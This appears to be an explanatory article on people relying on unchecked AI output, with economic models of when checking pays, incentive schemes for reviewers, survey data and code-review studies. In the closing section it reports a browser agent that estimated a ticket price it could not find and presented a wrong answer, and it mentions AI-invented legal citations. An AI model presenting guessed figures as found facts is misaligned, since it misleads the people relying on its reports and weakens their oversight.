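# Over-reliance on unchecked AI outputs and sudden loss of trust after failures

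## What relying on unchecked AI output means

Over-reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) roughly means using an AI system's output without checking it when a check would have been worth the effort. The concern predates current AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that in 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who studied how people work with automated machinery, sorted the failures they saw into misuse, where people rely on a machine too much, and disuse, where they rely on it too little. People now also have to decide how much to rely on machines in ordinary office work such as drafting, searching and summarising, where a wrong result can look much like a right one.

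In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a firm of thirty people sells three-page reports on small companies to banks and suppliers, who use them to decide whether to give those companies credit. Each report contains about twenty figures, such as turnover, debt, cash and number of employees, all taken from the company's filings. Analysts used to copy the figures by hand. Now an AI system extracts them and drafts the report, and an analyst spends half an hour checking every figure against the filings before the report goes out. In the first month, the analysts find several mistakes and the firm rewrites its instructions to the system. In the third month, they find one. By the sixth, an analyst with nine reports due on a Friday afternoon checks only the turnover and debt. A few weeks later she reads only the summary, and after that she forwards the reports without reading them, although nobody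 at the firm decided to stop checking.

### Trust, reliance, checks and audits

Trust is the analyst's belief that the system's figures are right, while reliance is what she does with its drafts, such as sending the report. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* makes the same distinction and adds that people also rely on AI to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or explore what a system can do. So the analyst may rely on a draft she half distrusts because she is short of time. A colleague may trust the system completely and still compare figures because the firm's insurer requires it.

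Researchers do not always separate trust from reliance. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, notes the distinction but uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a trial of an AI assistant for literature reviews, after which 22 of the 63 participants (34.9%) said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. The study classifies this answer as trust, though it is closer to an intention to rely. Participants who expected to save more time were also more willing to skip the check. The association was modest (a rank correlation of 0.30), and participants were reporting intentions after a short session, but it is what one would expect if reliance depends on convenience as well as belief in the AI.

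A check is a user's own examination of one AI output before using it. An analyst who compares twenty figures in a report with the filings is doing a check, which can catch mistakes only in that report. An audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of a sample of its outputs, whose result others can rely on. For example, an outside accountant could draw two hundred of last year's reports at random, compare them with the filings and publish the share that contained a serious mistake. Every client could use the result to judge the reports as a whole, but the mistakes in the unsampled reports would remain.

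Some arrangements fall between the two. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined a university course that gave students AI-generated study materials labeled as verified by an expert. Students said they relied on the label instead of checking the materials systematically, and that they trusted the verifier, whom they knew from tutorials, more than the model. This was sensible as long as the verifier kept checking carefully. The study warns that such a label can continue to reassure people after the verifier has started to skim. That can happen if the course produces more AI material than the verifier has time to check, or if a model update changes the kind of text the model produces. The study proposes recording who checked what, and when.

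The credit-report firm's letterhead is a label of the same sort. The banks never compared the figures with the filings themselves; they paid the firm to do it. When the analysts stop comparing them, the letterhead stays the same, so a bank can rely on a model's unchecked output while believing that an analyst has checked it.

### Too much reliance and too little

Most researchers define over-reliance by its outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), for example, says that users over-rely when they accept incorrect AI advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) measures both mistakes in teams that could consult two AI systems while playing question-answering games. The AI misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and they passed up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped. These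 percentages come from different sets of cases, so they don't show which mistake harmed the teams more. They do show that people can make both mistakes with the same tools, and *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that under-reliance, though less studied, can do as much harm.

Counting over-reliance by outcome works in an experiment, where the experimenter knows the correct answers, but it works badly for the firm, because the analyst has to decide whether to open the filings before anyone knows whether the draft contains a mistake. By the outcome definition, she over-relied on days when a figure happened to be wrong and relied correctly on every other day, although she did the same thing each time.

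To avoid this, over-reliance can be defined as using AI output unchecked when the expected harm from its errors outweighs the burden of checking. Under-reliance is then checking or discarding output when the burden of doing so outweighs the harm its errors would have done. On this definition, the analyst can over-rely for a year without sending out a wrong figure, just as someone can drive without a seat belt for a year and arrive everywhere safely. Sending out a wrong figure also doesn't prove that she over-relied. Nor does the definition depend on intention. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* describes over-reliance as typically unintentional, which fits the analyst's slow drift, but a manager who adds up the hours and ends the comparison in writing may be over-relying just as much, or may be right.

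Irlenbusch uses a third test, under which people over-rely when they follow an AI system, or hand decisions to it, despite evidence that it is unreliable. An advantage of this test is that it depends only on what the user could have known. Its weakness in a case like the firm's is that the evidence comes mostly from checking, so an analyst who never checks has none and would not count as over-relying.

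### When not checking is the right choice

Using AI output unchecked is not in itself a mistake. Nobody thinks people careless for trusting a calculator's sums without redoing them on paper. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that verifying AI output takes users time and mental effort, and that researchers have focused more on medicine and law, where errors have obviously serious consequences, than on the accumulated burden of everyday verification. An analyst who takes half an hour to check each of nine reports spends four and a half hours comparing figures, most of which will be correct.

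Whether that time is well spent depends partly on the error rate, the share of outputs on a given kind of task that contain a fault that matters. It also depends on the damage from an escaped error, a faulty output that someone uses because no check caught it. Suppose the firm also has the system summarise trade news for a staff newsletter, with the same error rate as in the credit reports. A wrong number in the newsletter calls for an apology, while a wrong debt figure in a credit report can cause a bank to lose the money it lent. The firm could reasonably check every credit report and no newsletters. Each task has a checking threshold, an error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. This threshold can be calculated from the cost of a check, the share of faults it catches and the harm an error does.

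The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The firm pays for the half hour of checking, while the bank bears most of the loss from a bad loan, so a firm that counts only its own losses will stop checking sooner than its clients would like. The firm can time a check, but it has to estimate the error rate, which is harder because many errors go unnoticed.

### Faults that show and faults that do not

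Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated goods with qualities a buyer can judge before paying, such as the colour of a coat, from experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not be able to judge even after use. In their standard example, a car runs when it comes back from the garage, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

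AI output can be any of these, depending on the task. A program that crashes the first time someone runs it behaves like an experience good, because its user finds the fault within minutes and with little harm done. Legal advice is often a credence good. A tenant who never files a claim because a chatbot wrongly told her she could not recover her deposit never finds out that she would have won. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined how Reddit users handle AI-generated legal advice. A minority compared answers from several models or showed the advice to other Reddit users, but in most accounts people acted on it without reporting any verification. Some of them may have checked and not mentioned it. The study's explanation is that the advice seems credible because it reads like competent legal guidance.

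A single credit report mixes all three sorts of quality. Anyone can see at a glance that the prose is clear and the layout tidy. If the assets and liabilities do not add up, a client will find out when pasting them into a spreadsheet. But suppose the system has taken the debt from last year's column instead of this year's. The figure is plausible, since it has the right number of digits and was correct a year earlier. If the bank lends and the borrower repays, nobody will look at it again. If the borrower fails eighteen months later, the bank will have many other explanations and may well not go back to the report.

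The quality of the prose in an AI-written report is a poor guide to whether its figures are correct, because current systems write well either way. *Usable Is Not Enough* suggests that fluent, confident, well-structured output can also weaken a user's sense that there is anything to check.

### Accepting things without looking

Economists call something information-insensitive when people accept it without inspection because learning its true quality is not worth the effort. A shopkeeper with a queue at the till, for example, accepts a twenty-pound note without checking it. She can do this without believing that every note is genuine, because forgeries are rare, she can lose at most twenty pounds, and testing each note would hold up her customers. Once the firm's analysts forward the AI's drafts unread, the drafts have become information-insensitive for them, as the finished reports always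 were for the banks.

This unchecked acceptance can end suddenly. If police warn that forged twenties are circulating in a town, shops start checking every note under a lamp, including genuine ones, and some refuse twenties altogether. Economists have built a theory of financial crises on this kind of sudden shift to checking.

Banknotes return to banks, where sorting machines pull out forgeries, so someone keeps a rough count of them even when shopkeepers aren't checking. Credit reports get no such later check, because they stay in the client's folder.

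### How many people and firms use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of employer businesses said they had, up from 17.3% in the first half of November 2025 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Among firms with 250 or more employees, the average over six surveys was 40.7% (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

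Other survey methods give much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Part of the gap probably comes from how much weight small firms are given. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in Census Bureau data for November 2025 to January 2026, but 32% did when firms are weighted by number of employees.

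In a Gallup poll, 52% of US workers said they used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 15% said they used it daily (Semafor, *More US employees are using AI, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup lists writing, research and problem-solving as the most common starting points, which are similar to the work of the credit-report firm.

All of these figures count AI use, whether or not anyone checks the output. In the Census survey covering 21 September to 4 October, 9.6% of firms said they did not know whether they used AI, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. These firms are unlikely to know who is checking the output.

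### From a skipped check to a demand for audits

Whether the analyst's forwarded file does any harm depends on later events. While nobody checks the figures, nobody learns the error rate, and it can rise unnoticed if the supplier updates the model or the firm starts covering companies whose filings have an unfamiliar layout. Competitors may have bought the same system and stopped checking for the same reasons. A fault in the system then affects them all at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

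A bank may eventually trace a bad loan to a debt figure from the wrong year, and a newspaper may print the story. This is a visible failure, an AI error or incident that becomes publicly known and changes what users believe about the system. Clients who never asked how the firm made its reports now ask about all of them, its competitors' clients start asking too, and they all request audits in the same week.

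It is unclear what will decide the outcome. If an audit can quickly separate sound reports from faulty ones, the firm may bring back the half-hour comparison and keep its AI system. If nobody can tell them apart, clients have no reason to pay more for a carefully checked report than for an unread one, and the careful firms go out of business first. Economists call this adverse selection, in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers cannot tell the difference. It could end the use of AI-drafted credit reports even if most of them had been accurate. The analysts may also keep forwarding files as before, after the bank writes off the loan and the newspaper moves on to another story.

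## When checking an AI output is worth its cost

An analyst at the credit-report firm who opens a draft has to decide how long to check it for mistakes. Checking takes time, but it may catch a mistake that would do far more damage once a bank had acted on it. The longer she carefully checks, the less likely she is to find another, because fewer mistakes are likely to remain.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when a person checking an AI draft should stop. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who builds AI software and discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped to prepare it. The core mathematics comes from Bernard Koopman, a mathematician who studied search problems for the US Navy in the 1940s and worked out how to use limited effort when looking for something that may not be there. Lijo applies the simplest case of his theory to AI drafts. The main steps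 are short enough to redo by hand.

### How long to look for a fault

Suppose that a share q of the system's drafts contain one fault that matters. When a draft does contain a fault, the analyst needs κ minutes on average to find it. If she searches steadily, with no clue to where the fault is, her chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, she has a 63% chance of finding an existing fault in five minutes, an 86% chance in ten and a 95% chance in fifteen.

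A fault that she finds takes R minutes to repair. A fault that escapes costs c minutes later on, and the person who loses those minutes may be the analyst, her manager or a client. Lijo's example sets R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped fault takes ten hours to put right. The expected total for one draft adds up the time spent checking, the repairs and the damage from escaped faults:

V + q × (1 − exp(−V/κ)) × R + q × exp(−V/κ) × c

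The best V is the one that makes this total smallest. To find it, consider what one more minute would be worth to an analyst who has already planned to check for V minutes. The chance that the draft contains a fault she will have missed by then is q × exp(−V/κ). In another minute she would find such a fault with a chance of roughly 1/κ, or one in five. Finding it saves c − R, the difference between a late repair and an early one. On average, then, the extra minute saves

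q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ

minutes. While this is more than one, she gains by going on. She should stop when it has fallen to exactly one, which happens when

q × exp(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The right-hand side is the checking threshold, which in the example is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the error rate is below that, she should send the report unread. If it is higher, rearranging the equation shows that she should spend a time equal to κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold.

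At an error rate of 10%, she should check each draft for about 12 minutes. Without checking, she would lose 60 minutes per draft on average (10% of 600). Checking for 12 minutes reduces the total to about 18 minutes, including the check. At an error rate of 1%, she should check for only 50 seconds, and even that saves her almost no time.

If a wrong number in the staff newsletter leads to half an hour of apologies and the other values stay the same, the threshold is 5/20, or 25%. For a credit report, the firm's threshold is 10% if it counts only its own share of the loss, say 60 of the 600 minutes. By that count, it would be justified in sending out unchecked reports with a 9% error rate, although the threshold for the firm and bank together is still 0.85%.

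### Why a better model makes work faster but not cleaner

The left-hand side of the stopping equation, q × exp(−V/κ), is also the share of reports that go out with a fault. So an analyst who knows the error rate and checks optimally always stops when this share has fallen to 0.85%, though she has to check for longer if the system makes more errors.

| Error rate of drafts | Minutes of checking | Reports sent with a fault | Expected total cost in minutes | Expected cost without checking |
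|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 25.8 | 180 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 18.3 | 60 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 5.9 | 6 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the firm replaces a system that gets 10% of drafts wrong with one that gets 1% wrong, its analysts spend eleven and a half fewer minutes checking each report. The banks still receive the same number of faulty reports, because the reduced checking offsets the lower error rate. They receive fewer only when the error rate drops below the threshold at which analysts stop checking altogether.

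Making drafts easier to check can shorten or lengthen the time spent checking, depending on the error rate. If the system linked every figure to its line in the filing and cut the average search from five minutes to two and a half, the threshold would fall to 0.42%. At an error rate of 10%, the analyst would then check for about eight minutes instead of twelve and let through half as many faults. At 1%, she would check for longer than before, about two minutes, because each minute would catch more faults.

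Checking time also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If an expert spends that long reviewing every output, the work can get at most 3.7 times faster, even if the AI produces perfect drafts instantly.

### What it costs to believe the error rate is too low

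The analyst can't see the error rate, so she acts on what she believes it is. Suppose she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%. She checks for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and makes fewer repairs, which saves her about 12 minutes a report. But 8.5% of her reports now go out with a fault instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes lost per fault, the extra faults add about 46 minutes per report, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If the firm records only the hours its analysts work, she'll look like one of its most productive people.

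Lijo shows that a user who believes the error rate is m times lower than it really is loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as the believed rate is still above the threshold. Small misjudgements waste little time. A user who believes the rate is half its true value loses a minute and a half per draft. The loss then climbs steeply, because each further increase in misplaced confidence removes checking that was catching more faults than the checking already dropped.

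Too much suspicion wastes less time than too much trust. An analyst who thinks a 1% error rate is 10% loses only seven minutes a report, because her long check catches some faults that a short one would have missed. Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of suspicion. That is right for someone who will use the draft anyway, but it doesn't cover a user so suspicious that she stops using the system and spends ninety minutes writing each report herself.

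A tenfold misjudgement is plausible. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) starts from the fact that users usually see only general measures of a system's quality, while what matters to them is its reliability on their own task. A system could get 99% of figures right across all company filings but 10% wrong for, say, shipping companies, whose accounts have an unusual layout. An analyst who covers shipping and has read only the overall figure would make the mistake in the example. The paper also argues that more capable models improve average quality without removing this unevenness. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), beliefs about the system are also decisive, because the benefit of a more capable system depends on how workers who misjudge it adjust their effort.

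### What happens without the assumptions

The result that the same share of faults escapes at every error rate above the threshold is exact only under strong assumptions. These are that a draft contains at most one fault that matters, repairs always succeed, and nobody loses time to false alarms. Another assumption is that the analyst decides in advance how long to check and keeps checking for the full time even if she finds a fault early.

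If she stops at the first fault instead, the escape rate is slightly higher with a better model. It is 0.84% when 2% of drafts are faulty, 0.77% when 10% are and 0.60% when 30% are. She gives up an unsuccessful search at the same level of remaining doubt in each case, but with a worse model more of her searches find a fault, so she gives up on fewer drafts.

Some results depend on how the chance of finding a fault grows with checking time. When Lijo tried curves on which a search becomes less productive, or more productive, the longer it lasts, checking time no longer rose with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of faults that escaped was no longer constant. But Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, a user who over-trusts the AI by underestimating its error rate checks no longer than a calibrated user and lets through at least as many faults.

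The exponential curve is a poor fit for the firm's original routine, in which an analyst compared all twenty figures in half an hour. She worked down a list, so every minute was equally likely to turn up the fault until she finished. With R = 10 and c = 600, every minute on the list is worth the same, so she should compare either all of the figures or none. Comparing all of them is worthwhile if the error rate is above about 5.1%, which is 30/590. If a new model brings the error rate down from 6% to 4%, she goes from checking everything and sending out no faulty reports to rightly checking nothing and sending out 4% of reports with a fault. The better model therefore leads to more faulty reports, although total costs fall. In Lijo's small experiment, AI reviewers with a short list of figures they could look up showed much the same all-or-nothing pattern.

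The threshold is also only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. The error rate takes a lot of work to learn, and in Lijo's example a firm would need hundreds of faultless audited drafts to justify not checking. The harm from a missed fault may be even harder to estimate, since it can fall on a client two years later. Lijo therefore suggests calculating how much harm a fault would have to do, measured in working time, to cancel out the time the AI system saves. If the system saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra faults per hundred tasks, the answer is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. A manager who can't say exactly how much harm a wrong debt figure would do may still be sure that it is equivalent to more than ten hours of work.

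### When other drafts are waiting

So far, a minute of the analyst's time has counted as one minute. On a Friday afternoon with nine reports due, it counts as more, because every report behind the one on her desk has to wait too. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in a model of a team that reviews AI drafts as they arrive. Its checking rule is nearly the same as Lijo's. The threshold is θ × κ/K, where κ is still the average time needed to find a fault, K is the loss from a fault that gets through, and θ is the value of a reviewer's time, which rises as the queue grows.

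The reviewers in this model glance at each draft, estimate its risk from signs such as vague citations or missing calculations, and check only the drafts whose risk is above a threshold. Bartolucci and Vivo compare two streams of drafts that arrive at the same rate, the second with more risky drafts in it. These need more review and cause more repeat work, so the team gets busier and its time becomes three times as valuable. The threshold therefore rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. By their formula, a draft with a 25% chance of containing an error gets about 26 minutes of review in the first stream and none in the second. A draft with a 50% chance gets 46 minutes in the first and 13 in the second.

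So reviewers check less when more of the drafts need checking. They are doing the best they can for the whole queue, not being complacent, which is how psychologists often explain lapses under pressure. The parameter values are illustrative, though, and the model leaves out working late or turning work away, which a real team might do in a bad week.

Errors that reviewers miss can also lengthen the queue when tasks come back for correction. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks return later and need more than two hours of correction. The average time per task is still lower with AI, at 51 minutes. But if a new task arrives every two hours on average, tasks wait about 42 minutes to be started, compared with 33 minutes when people do everything by hand, because an occasional long correction delays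 the tasks behind it. When the team is close to capacity, waits are shorter with AI because the time it saves matters more than the occasional long correction.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that reviewers respond to time pressure as the model predicts. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. AI may be adding to the pressure on patent offices. Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito calculates that if the work of reviewing grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which it exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years.

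### Paying someone to stay alert

In Lijo's model, the person who checks considers every downside, including those that fall on others, but an employee usually doesn't. Her employer may want every report checked but be unable to tell whether she has done it, since a checked report and an unchecked one look the same when the draft was right.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this problem gets worse as AI improves. Suppose that checking a report takes effort that an employee values at £2 and catches any fault, and that the firm pays her a bonus for each report that turns out to be correct. If 10% of drafts are faulty, checking raises her chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least £20 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% of drafts are faulty, it has to be at least £200, and at 0.1% it has to be at least £2,000. She would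 receive it for nearly every report, mostly for work that the AI had done correctly by itself.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules that depend only on which outputs were correct, such as a bonus for a perfect month, can't avoid the problem. The proven minimum payment under these rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p, but still has no upper limit.

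Both results assume that pay can't be negative. If a firm could fine the employee £200 for each fault that got through, she would have the same reason to check as with the £200 bonus, and the firm would almost never have to collect. Most employers can't impose such fines, but a professional who can lose her licence over a single bad mistake faces a similar penalty. The paradox is therefore probably weaker for auditors and surgeons than for people who label images for a few pence each.

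Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a small share of drafts, record the right answers and pay a bonus whenever an employee catches a planted error. If the firm does this to one draft in twenty and pays £40 for each catch, checking is worth an average of £2 per draft to the employee, however good the AI is. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors were debt figures with an extra zero, she would learn to look for extra zeros and might still miss a figure from last year's column. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the system's own past mistakes, which look natural, though there may not be enough of them.

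According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Bastani and Cachon find that a rational firm may delay adopting better AI, go without human checks and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people attentive. They also find that a system helps more if it is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, since people then know what to check. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon adds that anything that makes inspection faster or easier improves results. This fits Lijo's model, where easier checking was the change that could both speed up work and reduce errors.

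### Choosing what to delegate as well as what to check

The analyst's first decision is whether to use the AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this decision together with the decision to check. Each worker can do a task themselves, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. Workers differ in how much effort the task takes them and how well they spot the AI's errors.

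With the model's default numbers, a worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time by hand, while the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her employer. She is poor at spotting AI errors, so checking isn't worthwhile for her. Delegating lowers her chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss worth 1.4 units to her. She therefore does the task by hand if it takes her 1.3 units of effort, but delegates it if it takes her 1.5. Delegating in the second case leaves her 0.1 units better off and her employer, who also bears a small part of her effort in this model, more than two units worse off.

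Small differences between workers, or a small change in the AI, can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an upgrade raises the AI's success rate from 65% to 70%. Delegating now loses the worker only 0.7 units through lower success, down from 1.4, so workers who value the saved effort at between 0.7 and 1.4 units stop doing the task themselves. The upgrade thus lowers their success rate from 75% to 70%. Workers who are good at spotting errors do improve with AI, since they can delegate the task and correct the output. Huang and colleagues show that overestimating the AI makes over-delegation worse, but over-delegation can happen without any mistaken belief.

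The switches are this abrupt partly because, in the model, delegating half of the work is no more attractive than delegating all or none of it. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that grows faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of the time and the transition is smoother, but workers still over-delegate.

Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time and matched the experts on every finding in 39.5% of cases, down from 44.7% without it. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but the difference is two cases, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

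### When advice ends the user's own inquiry

Users do their own research as well as checking AI drafts, and AI advice can lead them to stop doing that research. Even if every figure in a draft is correct, an analyst who reads that a company is a low credit risk may skip a call to a supplier that would have changed her mind.

In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask when AI advice makes the final decision worse. They assume a user who knows exactly how reliable the advice is and updates her beliefs correctly, but who has to make an effort to find out more. Advice can make her decisions worse on average when there are three possibilities, but never when there are only two, such as a figure being right or wrong. In their example, a doctor is deciding whether to give a treatment that helps severe cases a lot, helps mild cases a little and harms a third group of patients. Without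 advice, she is unsure enough to order tests. The advice may make her confident enough to stop testing, even though she would have learned more from the tests about which patients to treat.

Chen and colleagues count only the quality of the decision and leave out the effort the doctor saves. Skipping the test may be sensible for her, as with Huang and colleagues' workers, even though the patient would have preferred it. Chen and colleagues also show that, wherever harmful advice is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that makes decisions worse before it makes them better.

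## How much people check AI output in practice

Research on how closely people watch machines long predates AI systems that can draft a report. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation complacency, which means watching an automated system too loosely to catch its failures. They concluded that it appears mainly when other work competes for people's attention, as it does for the credit-report analyst with nine reports due on a Friday afternoon. They also concluded that experts show it as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't cure it.

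People also miss faults more often when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. A better AI system makes fewer mistakes, so its users may miss a larger share of them.

Missing more faults doesn't prove over-reliance, however. In Lijo's model of checking, an analyst who checks for the optimal time finds about 91% of the faults when 10% of drafts are faulty, but only 15% when 1% are, because only a very short check is then worthwhile. To show over-reliance, a study needs at least a rough estimate of the error rate and of the harm an error does. Over-reliance is clearest when a check is easy and a mistake does serious harm, as when lawyers file court papers with citations that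 an AI invented, but such cases don't show how often people check. Most studies that do measure checking leave out the harm.

### What workers report

In the largest survey on the subject, the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Desmarais, 2025, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it*). More than 32,000 of them were workers, according to Melbourne Business School. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work and that 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

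The share varied widely between countries. KPMG's summaries (2025) put it at 78% in China, where 73% also said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The corresponding figures were 51% and 46% in New Zealand, according to KPMG, and 57% and 59% in Australia, according to Melbourne Business School.

These figures count people who have skipped a check but don't measure how often they skip one. An employee who once sent an AI-written meeting invitation without rereading it counts the same as one who never checks a contract. This could explain why the Melbourne figures seem to contradict *Alignment Debt*, which surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. In that survey, 92% of the users who had found AI output unreliable or locally irrelevant said they verified it, as did 81% of the others. The survey recorded only whether people verified outputs at all, so someone who checks half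 of what an AI produces could truthfully answer yes to both surveys.

The answers about mistakes are also hard to interpret, because employees can report only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and the published summaries don't link those mistakes to skipped checks or describe their consequences. The survey is good evidence that many workers sometimes use AI output without checking it, but it can't show how many of them were wrong to do so, and its answers are almost two years old.

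### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep better records of checking than most companies. When a developer submits a change to a program, a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the shared code. The company's systems record who reviewed each change, when, and whether the reviewer left comments.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 code changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed each month. By the end of the study, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of all changes to AI. The company's code review also changed over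 this period.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| a review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, as before the AI push, but approved about twice as many without commenting.

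Reviewers don't seem to have been easier on AI-written code than on other code. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, some labeled as AI-written and some not. People were about as likely to review the AI-written changes as the others, but wrote about 9% more comments on them and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to final acceptance. It seems more likely that reviewers checked less because there was too much to review, much as in Bartolucci and Vivo's model of a busy team, where reviewers check less as the queue grows.

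The company's usual measures of quality changed little. The share of submitted changes it accepted fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes went in, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. If unreviewed code had been causing obvious breakdowns within days, at least some of these numbers should have got worse, so the study is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

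Steady acceptance and revert rates are weak evidence that quality held up. A steady acceptance rate means little when reviewers look less closely, because they will accept more bad changes along with the good ones. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. The revert rate therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works today but that nobody will understand next year. A study by He and colleagues also found that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all changes grew 1.8-fold. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI.

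Many of the old reviews may have caught nothing, in which case the company lost little by dropping them. Even before the AI push, people were approving about half of all changes without comment. Alternatively, the reviews may have been catching the kind of faults that are now building up in the code. People did check a smaller share of the code, but these records aren't enough to establish over-reliance.

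Data from other software projects suggest that how much people check AI output depends on whose name is on it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted changes people made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Of the changes AI agents submitted by themselves, projects closed only 1.3% without a comment or review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than people's changes, though projects also accepted the agents' changes faster. A developer's name on an AI-assisted change may reassure others, as the credit-report firm's letterhead reassures the banks. But the agents' changes may also have drawn more comments because their tasks were harder or their code was worse.

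*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. The share of changes that a second person reviewed was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the changes by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many AI-written changes.

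### Looking for a mistake and missing it

An analyst who does open the filings can still overlook the wrong figure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at Microsoft Research in three studies of twelve people each. The participants, all employees of a large technology firm, used an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps for the user to review.

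One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent hadn't used the aquarium's own website.

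The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between displays. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the aquarium task, too, a user could have found every step sensible and still missed the invented ticket price.

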